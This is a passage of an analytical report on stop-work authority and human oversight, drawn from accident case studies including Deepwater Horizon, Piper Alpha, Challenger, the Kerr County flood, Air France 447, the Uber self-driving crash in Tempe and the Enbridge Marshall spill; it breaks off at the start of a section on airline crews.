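| Problem | How the operator might explain it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has no authority | "I'm not allowed to close that valve." | A new rule |
| The operator doesn't know about the authority | "I thought I had to ask first." | Clear instructions and drills |
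| The operator expects punishment for using it | "The last person who closed it lost a bonus." | Different treatment of people who stop work |

Companies waste money when they confuse being authorised to stop work, knowing about that authority, and daring to use it. Suppose a company authorises everyone to stop work, 80% of workers know this, and half of those who know would dare to do it. Then 40% of workers who see a danger will act. A perfect publicity campaign would raise that to 50%, whereas removing the fear would raise it to 80%. Reissuing the policy is the easiest response to an accident, but it would change nothing because everyone is already authorised.

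Hospital policy already gave Hofling's nurses grounds to refuse, so a new rule wouldn't have helped them much. The airline crews' fear of punishment belongs in the table's last row. Their fear of damaging relationships is harder to classify, because a captain can make a first officer's work miserable for a month without breaking any rule against reprisals.

These studies provide much less evidence about people who don't know that they have the authority to stop a job. An employer could check whether workers know by asking them, anonymously, whether they may stop the job they are doing and what happened to the last person who stopped one. Workers who don't know whether they may stop need better instructions, but instructions won't be enough if they all know the same discouraging story about the last person who did.

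## Accidents in which authority was missing or unclear

Researchers have seldom studied people who hold authority without knowing it, but accident investigators have found some. One was the captain of the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig whose crew lost control of an oil well about 40 miles off Louisiana on 20 April 2010. Gas from the well exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

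### Deepwater Horizon

The rig had an emergency disconnect designed to seal the well and release the rig from it, which would have cut off the fire's fuel. The captain didn't know he had the authority to use it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*.

Two people shared command of the rig. The offshore installation manager was in charge while it was attached to a well, and the master was in charge when it was moving between wells or in an emergency. The Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had allowed this arrangement because of what investigators called a "clerical error" in classifying the rig. The written rule was clear enough, but applying it required someone to recognise that an emergency had begun. When the explosions started, command did not pass to the master at once.

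The drilling crew saw the earliest signs of danger, abnormal pressures, from about 9 p.m., and by 9:50 they were trying to close the well. The officers on the bridge had far less time. They felt a jolt and saw gas alarms, and then someone on the drill floor phoned to report a "well control situation". The first explosion came immediately after the call. More gas alarms followed, then a second, more violent explosion, and the rig lost power.

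The subsea supervisor then arrived on the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The master told him to calm down and said, "We're not EDSing" (EDS is the emergency disconnect system). The supervisor went to the panel anyway. The well site leader, who was standing beside it, first told him that the crew had closed the well, then agreed that he should press the button. The supervisor pressed it and the panel lights changed as they should, but he worked out that the signal had never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes later, the installation manager reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it, and passed on the order. The supervisor replied that he had already pressed the button.

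The master's request for permission made no difference, because the disconnect had already failed. If the supervisor had obeyed the master, the confusion would have delayed the attempt by at least five minutes, but the attempt would presumably have failed anyway. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators rightly wrote only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect. They still recommended that every rig have one clearly designated person in charge, in normal operation and in emergencies. That seems right, since the disconnect might work on another rig, and stop-work authority wouldn't have settled who was in command.

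Pressing the button before the explosions might have worked, because the rig still had power. But the bridge had only moments between the call from the drill floor and the first blast. The drilling crew had much longer, but their main problem was working out what was happening in the well. Earlier that evening, the people monitoring it saw the pressure change but didn't recognise this as a sign that oil and gas were flowing in.

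The engines are a better example of missing authority. When gas reached the detectors, alarms sounded on the bridge, but nobody had set the system to stop the engines or close their air supply automatically. The bridge crew could have done this by hand, but they had no training or procedure on when to do it, and nobody did. Just before the explosion in the engine control room, staff there noticed the two running engines speed up, as diesel engines do when they draw in flammable gas. The investigators thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

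Stopping the engines would also have been dangerous, because they powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well and the electric pumps that supplied water to fight fires. Two years earlier, a loss of power had threatened the rig's ability to stay in position. An officer who shut down the engines because of a false alarm could have left the rig drifting while still attached to the seabed. An officer can't reasonably be expected to make that judgment for the first time with alarms going off, so the company needed to decide in advance how much gas, and where, would justify a shutdown.

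It's also uncertain how many lives a shutdown would have saved. All 11 of the dead were last seen on or near the drill floor, where the first explosion happened, or in the area where the crew handled drilling mud. Investigators thought electrical equipment on the drill floor probably set off that explosion, in which case stopping the engines couldn't have prevented it.

Several other safeguards were weak before anyone had to make a decision. The crew had set some gas detectors to send readings to a panel without sounding an alarm, so false alarms wouldn't wake people. They had also bypassed an automatic system that cut electrical power when ventilation failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been off for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. Fire drills took place at the same time each week, and drilling staff were excused. The crew had never practised for a blowout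 that forced them to abandon the rig. They therefore had little chance to rehearse the transfer of command.

The master was showing visiting company executives around that evening as the trouble developed. The investigators suggested that the visit might explain why the crew did not follow their procedure, which required them to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors went off. A senior member of the drilling crew, who was also on the tour, said he would otherwise have been on the drill floor during key tests of the well. The people with the most authority were occupied with the tour, although the visit did not change anyone's formal authority.

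### Piper Alpha

Waiting for permission may have done more harm on the night of 6 July 1988, when an explosion wrecked Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The fire killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary presented the inquiry's report to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

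The inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster concluded that it probably began with the night shift trying to start a spare pump after the main one had stopped. They knew the spare was due for maintenance, but not that the day shift had removed its safety valve and left a loose cover in its place. The permit recording this was in a different office, filed by trade rather than by location. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), as little as 30 kg of leaking fuel may have caused the first explosion.

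What followed depended partly on people on other platforms. Piper Alpha sent its oil ashore through a long pipeline, which two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, also used. The valve that should have isolated Piper Alpha from this pipeline seems not to have closed tightly. While the neighbours kept pumping, their oil could flow backwards into the burning platform. Macleod and Richardson give these times:

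| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
| 10:20 p.m. | Gas pipeline from Tartan bursts |
| 10:40 p.m. | Tartan starts shutting down oil production |
| 10:50 p.m. | Gas pipeline to the MCP-01 platform bursts |
| 11:00 p.m. | Claymore starts shutting down oil production |
| 11:20 p.m. | Gas pipeline to Claymore bursts |

The pipeline burst at 10:20 and released about three tonnes of gas a second, after which nobody could have saved the platform. The critical period for stopping the oil therefore lasted at most 20 minutes, and neither of the neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, began to shut down in that time. Halving the delay would not have been enough, because Tartan would have started to shut down just as the pipeline burst, and Claymore ten minutes later.

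Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil would probably have made a difference. Burning oil collected on a floor below the main fire, and its flames heated the gas pipelines until they failed. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, was more cautious, saying only that backflow from the pipeline may have fed the fire. He managed the Aberdeen office of a consultancy that had investigated the disaster for the Crown, and he wrote before Cullen's report came out. The platform also had its own fuel, and the pipeline to shore held about 70,000 tonnes of oil. A shutdown would have reduced the pressure driving that oil back towards Piper Alpha, but the fire might still have lasted long enough to burst the first gas pipeline.

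Even a manager with complete freedom to act would have found it close to impossible to release the gas safely in time. The pipeline from Tartan held about 450 tonnes. To empty it before it burst, operators would have had to burn off more than 22 tonnes a minute from the moment of the first explosion. The managers can plausibly be criticized for not stopping the oil, but it is unfair to blame them for the gas as well.

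The reason the managers took so long is harder to establish. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the Piper Alpha fire, gave one explanation at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). He said that Claymore's manager chose to wait for permission from the onshore emergency centre run by Occidental, which operated both platforms. Rae also thought the fire might have burnt itself out if the other platforms had stopped supplying it. He was on Piper Alpha, not Claymore, so he must have learned about the manager's decision afterwards.

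Tartan belonged to a different company, Texaco. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* attributes Tartan's failure to shut down to an industry in which stopping production would have ended the career of whoever ordered it. That may be true of the industry's attitudes, but it doesn't show what this manager was thinking. Cullen had the strong impression that nobody had prepared senior staff on either platform for this kind of emergency.

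Lack of formal power seems the least likely explanation. British law had made installation managers responsible for safety on their own platforms since 1971, and both men were in charge of the production they needed to stop. But the danger was on someone else's platform, and their own crews were in no obvious trouble.

The managers of the connected platforms also had poor information. The first explosion cut Piper Alpha's communications with its neighbours, which Macleod and Richardson say delayed the shutdowns. A manager who can't reach the burning platform might reasonably think that its crew has already isolated it. But shutting down unnecessarily would only lose his company some oil revenue, while continuing to pump by mistake would feed a fire with more than 200 people near it. A rule that connected platforms must stop pumping if they lost contact during a fire would have made the decision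 much easier and removed the need to phone Aberdeen.

On Piper Alpha itself, authority was clear but of little use. Rae said the installation manager gave no instructions while at least 84 people waited for them in the living quarters. The explosion had destroyed the public address system, smoke had covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and fire blocked the way to the lifeboats, where people were supposed to go under the emergency procedures. All the survivors got themselves to the sea by climbing down ropes or jumping from as high as 50 metres. At least 81 people were still sheltering in the main accommodation block when it fell into the water.

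A clear order to leave might have saved some of the people who died on Piper Alpha. It's hard to say how many, because the routes to the sea were dangerous and the manager couldn't easily reach everyone. No senior manager survived to explain what he knew.

An account that centres on the managers of the neighbouring platforms also has to consider the fire pumps. The crew normally switched the pumps to manual while divers were in the water, so that the intakes couldn't suck a diver in. On Piper Alpha this meant that they were on manual most of the time. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. Water couldn't have put out the oil fire, but it might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to delay or prevent the first rupture. Even that is uncertain, because the explosion may have damaged the water system and scale often blocked its nozzles.

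*Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) describes the disaster as an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions, most of them rooted in the organisation. That account fits the evidence better than one that blames only two hesitant managers. Their hesitation still mattered, because once nobody could reach the pumps, stopping the flow of oil was one of the few useful actions left.

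### Challenger

The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had hours to make their case, and their view prevailed for part of an evening. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for President Reagan, reconstructed a conference call from the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew the weather would be exceptionally cold and that the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, spring back into shape slowly when cold. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier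 flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the evidence. George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

In practice, Thiokol had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, but gave up when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. The four senior managers decided among themselves. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch.

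The NASA managers on the call didn't tell the officials with final authority over the launch that Thiokol had first advised against it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. On this account, Thiokol's management could have blocked the launch but gave in to pressure, and the engineers who saw the danger had no vote.

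In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage over several years on flights that returned safely, and had agreed each time that the risk was acceptable. She called this the "normalization of deviance" and rejected the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. By January 1986, O-ring damage was a familiar problem, and the engineers who objected to the launch had helped to write the official explanation for it.

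In Vaughan's view, the managers on the call were following NASA's usual standards, which required numerical evidence, and Thiokol's evidence looked weak. The engineers pointed out that the coldest flight had the worst leakage past a seal. But one of the warmest flights had leaked too, which made temperature seem unimportant.

They could have made a stronger case with data they already had. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damage, although the undamaged flights were just as informative. The commission later found signs of heat damage after only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but after all three launches below that temperature. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven damaged ones is about 2%. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose the 61°F dividing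 line after seeing the results. Still, a manager who saw the full comparison would have found it harder to call the evidence inconclusive.

If the commission is right, NASA mainly needed to make sure that objections reached the top. Vaughan's account implies that this might have achieved less than the commission expected, because the senior officials shared the same history and would probably have asked the same questions about the data. Her account doesn't entirely excuse the managers, though. Lund told the commission that he had felt obliged to prove that the boosters would fail, when contractors normally had to show that they were ready. Neither the history of the O-rings nor NASA's respect for numbers explains this reversal very well.

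A different decision would have prevented the deaths more clearly in this case than in any of the others. The shuttle was safe on the ground and could have waited for warmer weather, though this would have further delayed a launch that NASA had already postponed. The gain might have been temporary, because the joint had leaked at 53°F and Thiokol's proposed limit would therefore have protected this crew much better than later ones.

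The launch went ahead even though engineers at Thiokol spoke up against it. Boisjoly and Thompson stated their concern, gave reasons and repeated it to people who outranked them, which is roughly what assertiveness courses teach. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also argued for a delay after the company had reversed its position. None of them could stop the launch by refusing to agree to it.

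### The Kerr County flood

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and killed more than 100 people there, including 27 campers and counsellors from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. The National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. and declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, at 4:03.

Three county officials had leading roles in an emergency, and they described their night at a legislative hearing in Kerrville on 31 July:

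- William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, had been ill the day before and had missed calls with state officials about the weather. He was asleep until about 5:30 a.m.
- Larry Leitha, the sheriff, was asleep until about 4:20.
- Rob Kelly, the county judge, who under Texas law directs the county's response to emergencies, was at his house on Lake Travis, outside the county. He also slept through the first hours of the flood.

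The county seems to have had nobody awake who was clearly responsible for acting on the warnings. Nobody could fairly expect all three officials to stay up on every night with a flood watch, but a duty officer with a phone and permission to send alerts could have acted instead.

The San Antonio television station KSAT obtained a recording of emergency radio traffic. In it, a firefighter who could see water over the highway asked the sheriff's dispatchers at 4:22 a.m. to alert residents of Hunt, a riverside community, through CodeRED, the county's phone-alert system. The dispatcher asked the firefighter to stand by and said "we have to get that approved with our supervisor." Residents reported receiving the first CodeRED messages more than an hour later.

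The recording shows that a request for an alert waited for approval, but approval may not have taken the whole hour. Somebody also had to write the message, choose who would get it and send it, while the dispatchers were answering calls from people trapped by the water. If the supervisor agreed within two minutes, most of the delay had another cause.

It is also unclear how much an alert at 4:22 would have achieved. Staff at Camp Mystic had already started moving girls out of cabins near the river, so it would not have given them a head start. People downstream had more time because the flood reached them later, but phone coverage along the river was patchy, and residents usually had to sign up to get CodeRED messages on their mobiles. The Weather Service had already sent warnings to phones without needing the county's approval, and many people slept through them, had no signal or didn't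 leave.

An alert soon after the 1:14 warning would probably have helped more people, but the danger was less obvious at that hour. Forecasters issue many flash flood warnings in that part of Texas, and most aren't followed by a disaster. Thomas told legislators that the information available overnight had not clearly pointed to a catastrophe. If the county had woken everyone along the river for each warning, people might have started to ignore the messages.

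The county could reasonably have treated the two kinds of message differently. A firefighter's report from a flooded road is much better evidence than a forecast, and a mistaken alert at 4:22 would have done little more than wake people unnecessarily. The county could have given dispatchers standing permission to send an alert whenever a firefighter or deputy at the scene asked for one, and required a supervisor's approval only in less certain cases.

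### What a case report can establish

Investigators can often find out who asked for permission, and roughly when, from recordings or from several witnesses who agree. To show that the request caused harm, they must also work out what would have happened without it, which usually requires a different kind of evidence. On Piper Alpha the answer depends on how oil flows through a leaking valve, and in Kerr County on whether people woken by a phone message would have left their homes.

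Something is usually considered a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the master's request for permission on the Deepwater Horizon was not a cause. The missing procedure for stopping the engines might have been a cause of some of the damage, but perhaps not of the deaths. The decision at Thiokol was clearly a cause of the Challenger accident.

A failure isn't necessarily the main cause of a disaster just because the disaster wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose a fire becomes a disaster only if the water pumps fail, a valve leaks and a neighbouring manager waits for permission. Each of these is a cause, because removing any one would prevent the disaster. If the pumps fail in half of all fires, the valve leaks in a tenth and the manager waits in a fifth, all independently, one fire in 100 will become a disaster. Halving any of the three rates would reduce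 this to one in 200, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to halve, even if investigators spent most of their report on another.

Investigators' findings also depend on what they were asked to investigate. The Coast Guard's volume on the Deepwater Horizon concentrates on events from 9:50 p.m., when the well was already out of control, because a separate agency was responsible for investigating the drilling. It therefore gives more space to confusion on the bridge than a history of the whole accident would. Witnesses' interests also affect their accounts. A manager who says he was waiting for orders is describing his state of mind, but he is also shifting some of the blame to whoever should have given them.

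Four cases can't show how often missing authority leads to harm, even leaving aside hindsight and the choice of famous disasters. They do show that the problem is real and takes different forms, which affects the choice of remedy. A single named commander might have helped on the Deepwater Horizon if the equipment had worked, but Thiokol already had a clear chain of command, which its managers used to overrule the engineers.

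Organisations could make future reports more informative by recording when someone asks for permission and when the answer comes. If a county dispatcher waited 50 minutes for a supervisor to approve an alert, the county should change who can approve alerts. If the supervisor answered in two minutes but sending the alert took another 50, the county should look at its staffing and software, because a new approval rule would save at most two minutes.

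## Accidents in which the overseer was not ready

In the next three accidents, two pilots, a test driver and several shifts of pipeline controllers could all have done the right thing without asking anyone for permission. The time they had ranged from a few seconds to most of a day.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and everyone died. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives a second-by-second account from the flight recorders:

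| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot who is flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovers |
| 0:45 | The other co-pilot starts calling the captain, who is resting |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1:32 | The other co-pilot takes the controls, and the first takes them back |
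| 1:37 | The captain returns |
| 1:40 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4:12 | An alarm warns that the aircraft is about to hit the surface |
| 4:23 | The recording ends |

The original fault was minor. Every speed display was working again within about a minute, and the A330 holds roughly level flight after such a failure unless a pilot moves the nose up or down. Gentle corrections to keep the wings level would probably have been enough. But the co-pilot who was flying moved his sidestick almost fully from side to side, overcorrecting much like the novices Bainbridge described. He also kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots learn in their first few hours of training to recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

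The crew knew at once that something was wrong, needed nobody's permission to act, and could have lowered the nose in seconds, but they used up their time trying to work out what was happening. BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back, so the crew had less time than the table suggests.

The cockpit displays and alerts made the problem harder to diagnose. The aircraft's computers had rejected the speed readings, but the pilots received no message about this. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made the crew think they were in danger of flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

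Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, though a synthetic voice was repeating the word "stall". The BEA found that on earlier flights that had lost their speed readings, almost all the crews who heard this warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant.

The warning then became misleading. To prevent false alarms, its designers had made it switch off when all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the stall took them below that. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. A pilot who trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and pulling up ended it. The warning was starting and stopping when the captain entered the cockpit.

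The captain was entitled to his rest and had left about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. BEA questioned his timing, because the flight would have passed through a stormy region if he had waited about 15 minutes. It also criticised the way he left, having implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy. That co-pilot had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other had 4,479. The more experienced co-pilot soon took the lead without anyone saying so.

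It was therefore a little unclear who had authority, but clearer authority probably wouldn't have saved the flight. When the senior co-pilot briefly took the controls, he steered left and didn't lower the nose.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. The margin is much smaller in cruise, where the wings' normal angle to the air is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the warning. Bainbridge worried about skills fading, but these pilots had never had much chance to learn to fly by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise.

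Poor training can't be the whole explanation, since other crews had lost their speed readings and landed safely, and they hadn't used the official procedure either. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew about these incidents but didn't notice that pilots weren't using the procedure. They took its existence and the safe outcomes as a sign that the risk was under control, and so overestimated how reliable pilots were as a safeguard.

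### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental software. A single operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by braking or steering.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, combines the car's data with video of the operator:

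| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
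| 1.0 | Still delaying | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also couldn't account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

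Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided. When the delay ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

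The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph when the software predicted the collision. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph if it had immediately braked at 0.71 g, the most the software allowed. This estimate is optimistic, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had also limited how sharply the software could apply them.

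The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse, but the car had clearly lost a useful safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention.

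The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. That is probably enough, though the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it raise some doubt. The operator in Tempe looked down for about five of the last six seconds and looked up too late to prevent the crash.

She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the software, but its records showed no such activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

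The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which seems right but incomplete. The operator started streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply drift during the drive. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which gave her a lot of experience of not being needed. Streaming broke a clear rule, though the job made that rule hard to follow.

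Uber had made the driver's job harder still by removing a second employee from the car. Until the autumn of 2017, this employee had sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, using a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that GM's self-driving company, Cruise, used two people per car. Even if a second employee had also missed Herzberg, as two people watching the same road may, it would have been enough for them to notice that the driver was looking at a phone.

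The company also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody seems to have reviewed any video of this operator before the crash, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Her managers had almost no information about whether she was doing the main part of her job.

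In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This is close to what Elish would predict, since the only person convicted was the human nearest the machine. It isn't a perfect example, because she could have stopped the car and had chosen not to watch the road. But she had no say in the braking delay, the missing colleague or the unwatched camera. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor.

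### The Marshall pipeline

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge broke open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The staff who controlled it were in Edmonton, Alberta, and were finishing a planned shutdown. They didn't discover the rupture for more than 17 hours:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures and alarms sound in Edmonton |
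| That evening | Residents start reporting a smell to local emergency services |
| 26 July, about 4 a.m. | Staff restart the pipeline, then shut it down again |
| About 7 a.m. | They restart it a second time and shut it down again |
| After 11 a.m. | A supervisor approves a third restart, just before an outside caller reports the oil |

About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and some of it reached the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings in 2012.

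The controllers thought they were seeing column separation. If the pressure in a pipeline drops too low, the column of liquid can break and leave a gap filled with vapour. When the pumps restart, less oil comes out than goes in, because some of it fills the gap. A rupture also causes low pressure and missing oil. The early alarms came during a shutdown, when low pressure is easy to explain.

Column separation and a leak call for opposite responses. Staff believed that they could correct column separation by raising the pumping pressure, according to Michigan Public (2012), a local broadcaster, but raising the pressure in a leaking pipe forces more oil out. The two restarts lasted about an hour and a half in total and accounted for 81% of the spill, or roughly 683,000 gallons. If the staff had left the pipeline switched off, they would have prevented most of the spill even without finding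 the leak.

Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reported that three shifts had ignored the alarms, but "misread" would be more accurate. The staff noticed both the alarms and the large difference between the oil going in and the oil coming out, and they kept giving the same explanation for both.

That explanation was plausible at first. A 30-inch pipe holds about 187,000 gallons a mile, so the missing oil would have filled three to four miles of the 293-mile line. Column separation is also much more common than a rupture. If column separation affected one restart in ten and a rupture affected one in 10,000, an alarm that fit both equally well would be 1,000 times as likely to come from column separation.

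But the gap left by column separation eventually fills, so an alarm that persists is evidence of a rupture. Suppose column separation is 1,000 times as common as rupture, but only one case in 1,000 lasts beyond a certain time, while every rupture does. Once that time has passed, the two explanations are equally likely, and nobody should keep pumping oil into a pipe that has an even chance of being broken. These numbers are invented, but they show why a pipeline company might want a strict time limit on pumping during an alarm.

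Enbridge's procedures required staff to shut a pipeline down if they were still uncertain about its condition after ten minutes. The investigators concluded that control room staff had come to accept departures from the procedures, much as NASA had come to accept O-ring damage.

The wording of the rule may also have been a weakness. A controller who is confident he is seeing column separation may not consider the pipeline's condition uncertain, so he may not think the ten-minute limit applies. A limit on unexplained missing oil would reduce this problem because it wouldn't depend on anyone's confidence.

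A supervisor approved the third restart, which would have sent more oil into the wetland. The supervisor shared the controllers' mistaken picture of the situation, so the approval was a weak check on their decision. The people with independent evidence were the residents who could smell the oil. The NTSB blamed poor public education about pipelines for the spill continuing for nearly 14 hours after the first report of an odour.

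The NTSB also blamed inadequate training of the control-room staff. Three years later Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board (2013), inspected the Edmonton control room and issued an order about unresolved problems.

### Comparing the time budgets

The table shows how long a correct response would have prevented all or most of the harm, and what happened at each step.

| | Air France 447 | Tempe | Marshall |
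|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About a minute and a half | Two to four seconds | About ten hours, until the first restart |
| Detect | Immediate | Used up nearly all the time | Immediate |
| Diagnose | Never completed | Barely started | Never completed without outside help |
| Get permission | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed to leave the pumps off |
| Act | Lower the nose | Brake | Leave the pumps off |

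Lack of time can't explain all three accidents. It comes closest to explaining the Tempe crash, where a few more seconds might have been enough, because the operator did look up. The Air France crew might have recognized the stall with another ten minutes, though the captain, who came to the problem fresh, didn't recognize it in nearly three minutes. At Marshall, extra time made things worse because the staff used it to restart the pipeline.

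Of these overseers, only the operator in Tempe failed to intervene. The pilots and the pipeline controllers intervened a good deal, and their interventions caused most of the damage. The pilot turned a one-minute instrument fault into a stall, and the controllers pumped most of the oil into the wetland. Telling the pilots or controllers to act faster wouldn't have helped. They needed to know which state was safe and to have a strong habit of staying in it until they understood the problem.

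The engineers at Thiokol understood the risk to *Challenger* but lacked the power to stop the launch. Nobody in the Airbus cockpit understood that the aircraft had stalled, nobody in Edmonton understood that the pipe had burst, and the operator in Tempe wasn't looking. None of these is a clear example of someone who sees a danger and can't bring themselves to act. The last three were failures of monitoring, so they support better monitoring at least as much as they support the view that monitoring isn't enough. A message reading "airspeed unreliable", or an alert when the Uber car first detected something it couldn't classify, might have done more good than any change to the overseer's powers. Such an alert would have to be selective, or operators would soon ignore it.

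An overseer can be unready for lack of training, attention or procedural discipline, and fixing one of these does not necessarily fix the others. The high-altitude practice that the Air France crew lacked would not have helped a driver who was watching television, and a camera monitoring that crew's attention would have shown two men working as hard as they could.

All three organisations could have discovered the problem earlier. Airlines had reports of crews who lost their airspeed readings and didn't use the procedure. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones. Enbridge could have checked how often its controllers exceeded the ten-minute limit. These signs are easier to pick out now, and Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, a reanalysis of the Tempe crash, repeats the standard warning that people who know how an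 accident ended overestimate what they would have foreseen. But the organisations could have watched an hour of driver video each week, or counted how many crews had followed a procedure, without foreseeing a particular accident.

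## Records of oversight across many events

By reviewing an hour of driver video a week, Uber could have estimated how often its drivers failed at oversight, a rate that no accident report contains. Calculating it means dividing the number of failures by the number of chances to fail, and the number of chances is usually harder to get.

### Airline crews

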